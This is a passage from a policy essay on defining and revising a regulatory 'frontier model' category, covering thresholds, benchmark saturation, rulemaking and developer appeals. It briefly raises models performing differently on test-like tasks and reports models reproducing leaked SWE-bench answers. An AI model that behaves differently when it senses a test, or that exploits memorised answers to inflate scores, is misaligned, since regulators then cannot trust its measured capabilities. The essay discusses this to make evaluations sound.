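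3. Was the score still rising at those limits, and how many answers were refusals or unfinished?
4. How did the model do on questions that nobody had published?
5. Who checked the official answers, and how many were wrong?
6. Is the threshold inside the confidence interval?
7. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and did they report every run?
8. Has the developer advertised a higher score, and what explains the difference?
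9. Does the model do better on realistic tasks than on ones that look like a test?
10. What has changed in the model or its software since the test?

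## Revising the category and letting developers contest it

A regulator can fix the threshold at one level or let it rise with the leading models. A fixed threshold covers more models as time passes. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that the number of new models exceeding thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations will grow each year. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

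A law can also fix a level of capability by tying it to a particular year. *Legal Considerations* describes a May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 that covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. That level would stay the same even if better training methods let developers reach it with far less compute.

### Three definitions that move

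The EU AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models of the day, while two other definitions compare it with the best models of a year ago.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies the term to any general-purpose model or system at most a year behind the best ones.

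GPT-5 shows how wide these definitions can be. In mid-August 2026 it was a year old, and about 40 later models had scored higher on Epoch AI's index. If GPT-5 was the best model when it came out, both one-year definitions would have covered roughly those 40 models, as well as GPT-5 itself until a better model had been out for a year. The AI Act's looser wording might cover all of them or only the top three.

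The one-year definitions differ in details that would matter in a law. The Frontier Model Forum accepts either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, while the auditing paper uses only general benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that it could therefore miss a model that was trained on specialised data and is dangerous in one field, and suggests adding separate thresholds for particular risks. The Forum also compares models only with widely deployed ones, so a model that its developer restricts to selected partners, like Claude Mythos Preview, never raises the standard that other models must meet. The Forum wrote its definition to decide which companies can join, and deliberately made it broad.

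Both definitions depend on the pace of progress. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a slowdown would leave very few systems in the category. Under the Forum's definition, a new model wouldn't qualify if it only matched the best model of a year ago, however dangerous both were. The paper's own definition would include such a model, so the category might shrink at first and then grow as slower developers caught up.

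### When a model leaves without changing

Suppose a developer releases Kestrel, the best model in the world, in January 2027, and it breaks into 12 of 40 simulated company networks in a government test. In April a competitor releases a better model. By April 2028 the competitor's model has been out for a year, so Kestrel leaves the category under both one-year definitions. It might leave sooner under the AI Act. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some models will drop out this way each time the regulator raises the threshold.

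Kestrel can still break into the same 12 networks, but its developer may no longer have to report incidents or protect the model from theft.

One reply is that the world has changed even though Kestrel hasn't. Companies have had 15 months to fix the flaws that Kestrel can exploit, so Kestrel might now get into only two networks with up-to-date software. An attacker who can use the competitor's model gains little from Kestrel. The regulator has also seen what people do with Kestrel, and *Legal Considerations* proposes for this reason that models be allowed to leave the category once regulators understand them.

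This reply is reasonable for some cyberattacks, but it fails if defences haven't improved. Many hospitals run old equipment that nobody updates, and protection against a new pathogen can take years to develop. The reply also fails if the better models have strong safeguards. Kestrel could then be the most capable model that attackers can use, especially if its developer publishes the weights once its duties end. Experience with Kestrel as an online service would be weak evidence of what people would do with a copy they could modify. Better software could even make Kestrel more dangerous than it was at release.

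A regulator could let the moving threshold decide which models enter the category, but require a new test before a model leaves. It would run Kestrel again on the 40 networks, with current defences and the best current software around the model. The duties attached to Kestrel could end if it got into two networks, but would continue if it got into 12. The category would grow faster than under a purely moving threshold, but the regulator could drop duties that no longer serve a purpose, such as frequent reports on newly discovered abilities, and keep the duty to protect the model against theft.

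### How quickly the tests wear out

A threshold also needs revision because the benchmarks behind it can become saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant, so a new benchmark may not last much longer than an old one.

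Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a one-point rule, under which a test scored out of 100% leaves their basket once the three best models all reach 99%. Recent scores on four of the six tests are high, but none of the four clearly meets the rule.

| Test | Best scores | Three models at 99%? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (September 2026) | 92.4%, 91.6%, 91.5% | No |
| GPQA-diamond (September 2026) | 95.5%, 95.2%, 94.7% | No |
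| MATH-level-5 (GPT-5) | About 98% | No |
| HumanEval (spring 2026) | 97.3%, 96.3%, 96.3% | No, though another figure for the best score is about 99% |

The first two rows come from Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* and *GPQA Diamond* leaderboards. LLM Reference lists a later GPQA-diamond score of 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, from an October test by Epoch AI. The three HumanEval scores in the table come from CodeSOTA, though its history page, *HumanEval*, gives a best score of about 99%.

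Vals AI considers both of its tests saturated and no longer runs them on new models. This is a problem for the one-point rule, because models may never record a 99% score on tests that are no longer run. A regulator that used the rule would have to keep running the old tests itself.

The rule does let the regulator lower the maximum if some questions have wrong answers. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions. If nine were faulty, the highest fair score would be 95.5%, and the three best models would all be within a point of it. With eight, the third model would narrowly miss. The regulator's judgement about one question could therefore decide whether the test stays in the basket.

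Akhtar and colleagues use a formula that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical uncertainty:

S = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

S is close to 1 when the models are indistinguishable, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. On the Vals AI scores, S is about 0.97 for GPQA-diamond and 0.72 for MMLU-Pro. But to stop very large tests from dominating the results, the formula calculates the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. With the usual calculation, which counts all of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 or so questions, the standard error falls from 3.8 points to less than 0.4 and S falls almost to zero, which would mean the test still separates the leading models well.

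When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change for all 60 benchmarks, their order stayed similar, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. If a law automatically retired tests at a certain value of S, this choice would strongly affect which tests it retired.

### A test that failed before it was saturated

SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test in the basket, became unreliable in a way that the one-point rule doesn't detect. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after three experts checked each problem. In February 2026, four months after the Joint Research Centre published the basket, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the test, even though the best score was only 80.9%.

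OpenAI had examined 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected programs that worked. If those 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, the real maximum would be about 83.6%, which is still more than a point above the best score.

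The models had also seen some of the answers. For certain tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them drew on the software's release notes.

OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so a regulator shouldn't retire the test on OpenAI's word alone. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also calls the test flawed and estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors. A regulator needs to check for wrong answers and leaked questions as well as high scores.

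### Updating every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose revising four things every six months: the benchmarks, the threshold, the resulting list of models, and the instructions for running the tests. An expert group could help choose new benchmarks. With the first update in April 2026, the regulator could have removed SWE-bench Verified about two months after OpenAI's announcement.

Scores on a new benchmark can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. In the study's example, the reference model, GPT-4o, set the threshold with its score of 0.99 on HumanEval. If the regulator replaced HumanEval with a harder test, 0.99 would represent a different level of capability, so the regulator would have to retest the reference model and every model near the threshold. It can't retest an old model that the developer has withdrawn, so it should arrange access to the reference models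 in advance and use the old and new tests side by side for one cycle.

Using larger tests and regularly replacing questions should help a basket last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in larger tests, though part of this effect comes from their formula. They also recommend deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark.

### Who may change the threshold

A legislature has the most democratic authority to change a threshold, but it is usually the slowest body to do so. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027. But it fixed the $100 million cost threshold in statute, so only the legislature could have changed that threshold, even if computing became much cheaper.

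The EU gives the European Commission more freedom, letting it amend the thresholds by delegated act unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. California's current law only requires an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation points out. The Commission can update its thresholds quickly, but apparently it still hasn't done so.

A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them, and publish a final rule, then wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. According to *Legal Considerations*, moving from the proposed rule to the final one takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. An agency could hardly update a category every six months this way. It can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting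 period for a rule on AI chip exports to China. Congress can also shorten the process by law.

US agencies also need clear authority to define the category. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too big. The court upheld the rule because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, so a similar definition of "frontier model" would be easier to overturn unless Congress had explicitly told the agency to write one. An agency allowed to update a compute threshold might not be allowed to replace it with a capability test.

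An expert panel can act fastest and probably understands the tests best, but voters can't remove its members, and many experts have ties to AI companies. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on capabilities, in consultation with industry. Consulting companies would bring in technical knowledge, but it would also let them argue for a definition that leaves out their own models.

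The work is probably best divided among the legislature, an agency and a panel. The legislature would decide which harms the category should prevent and authorise the agency to change both the metric and the threshold. The agency would set the threshold and take responsibility for it, and the panel would recommend tests in public. *Legal Considerations* similarly favours combining a broad definition in the statute with a detailed one from an agency.

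Updating quickly makes planning harder, because a developer that starts work on a model in January could face a different threshold in July and another the following January. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, describes the wider dilemma that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. As a compromise, a change that releases models from duties could apply immediately, provided the models pass the exit test, while one that adds models to the category would normally come with several months' notice. In an emergency, the agency could add models at once, but the change would expire after six months unless the agency confirmed it through the normal process.

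### What a fair challenge needs

Even a well-chosen threshold will sometimes put a model in the wrong category. The developer can challenge the decision effectively only if it knows how the regulator reached it. The regulator should publish the scoring method, the threshold and the test conditions before it tests any model. It should then send the developer a draft decision that includes the score, the model version and the margin of error. The Commission already sends a draft decision before it rejects a developer's arguments.

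The developer also needs access to the evidence. Suppose a model scores just above the threshold, and its developer believes the model had memorised some of the questions. The developer could show that the model does much worse on new questions of equal difficulty, and the regulator could check this with new questions of its own. Under the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, the regulator's result prevails if the regulator gets much better performance than the developer did with the methods the developer claimed to use. This is a sensible defence against deliberately weak testing, but the developer should be able to see the test records in case the regulator made a mistake.

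Both sides need deadlines. A developer might have 30 days to object and the regulator 60 days to decide. If a model automatically left the category when the regulator missed its deadline, developers could escape by overwhelming a small office with evidence. But if all the duties continued until the regulator decided, it would have little reason to hurry. A compromise is to keep the less burdensome duties after a missed deadline, such as protection against theft and incident reports, and suspend more burdensome ones, such as a long delay before release, unless the regulator has specific evidence of danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that technically skilled regulators could also grant quick exemptions in clear cases.

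Developers will challenge decisions that put their models in the category but rarely decisions that leave them out. If only developers can appeal, successful challenges will shrink the category, even if the original errors were equally common in both directions. Independent researchers should also be able to challenge exemptions. The EU's scientific panel can do something similar by alerting the Commission to a model.

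### Challenging a secret test

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to game a test, but also to find mistakes in it. OpenAI could show that SWE-bench Verified rejected working programs because its engineers could read the problems and the scoring code. If a regulator had kept them secret, a developer would have seen only a low score. But publishing the problems also let the answers get into the models' training data, and OpenAI now wants more tests written in private.

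Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private tests saturate more slowly than public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. The result is unsurprising, since models can still score higher by becoming more capable even if hiding the questions stops them from memorising the answers.

A regulator can keep its test questions secret and still publish the threshold, the number of attempts and the scoring method, which reveal little that would help someone cheat. It could also publish old questions when it replaces them, so that developers could check past results. This would come too late for a developer whose model had already missed its release date, but it would give the regulator a reason to check its questions carefully.

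In a current dispute, an independent expert accepted by both sides could inspect the secret questions, giving the developer a meaningful check without revealing them. If the expert checked 100 questions chosen at random and found no errors, the share of faulty questions would probably be below 3%. The expert should also examine every question that decided the result, since even a 1% error rate can affect the result for a model close to the threshold.

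Some questions, such as tasks that reveal how to make a weapon or attack a particular power station, are too dangerous to publish even after the regulator retires them. For these, as for the classified American cyber benchmark, the expert would need a security clearance and the developer might never see the evidence. The heavier the duties that follow from such a test, the stronger the case for having a second, independent team repeat it before the regulator makes a final decision.
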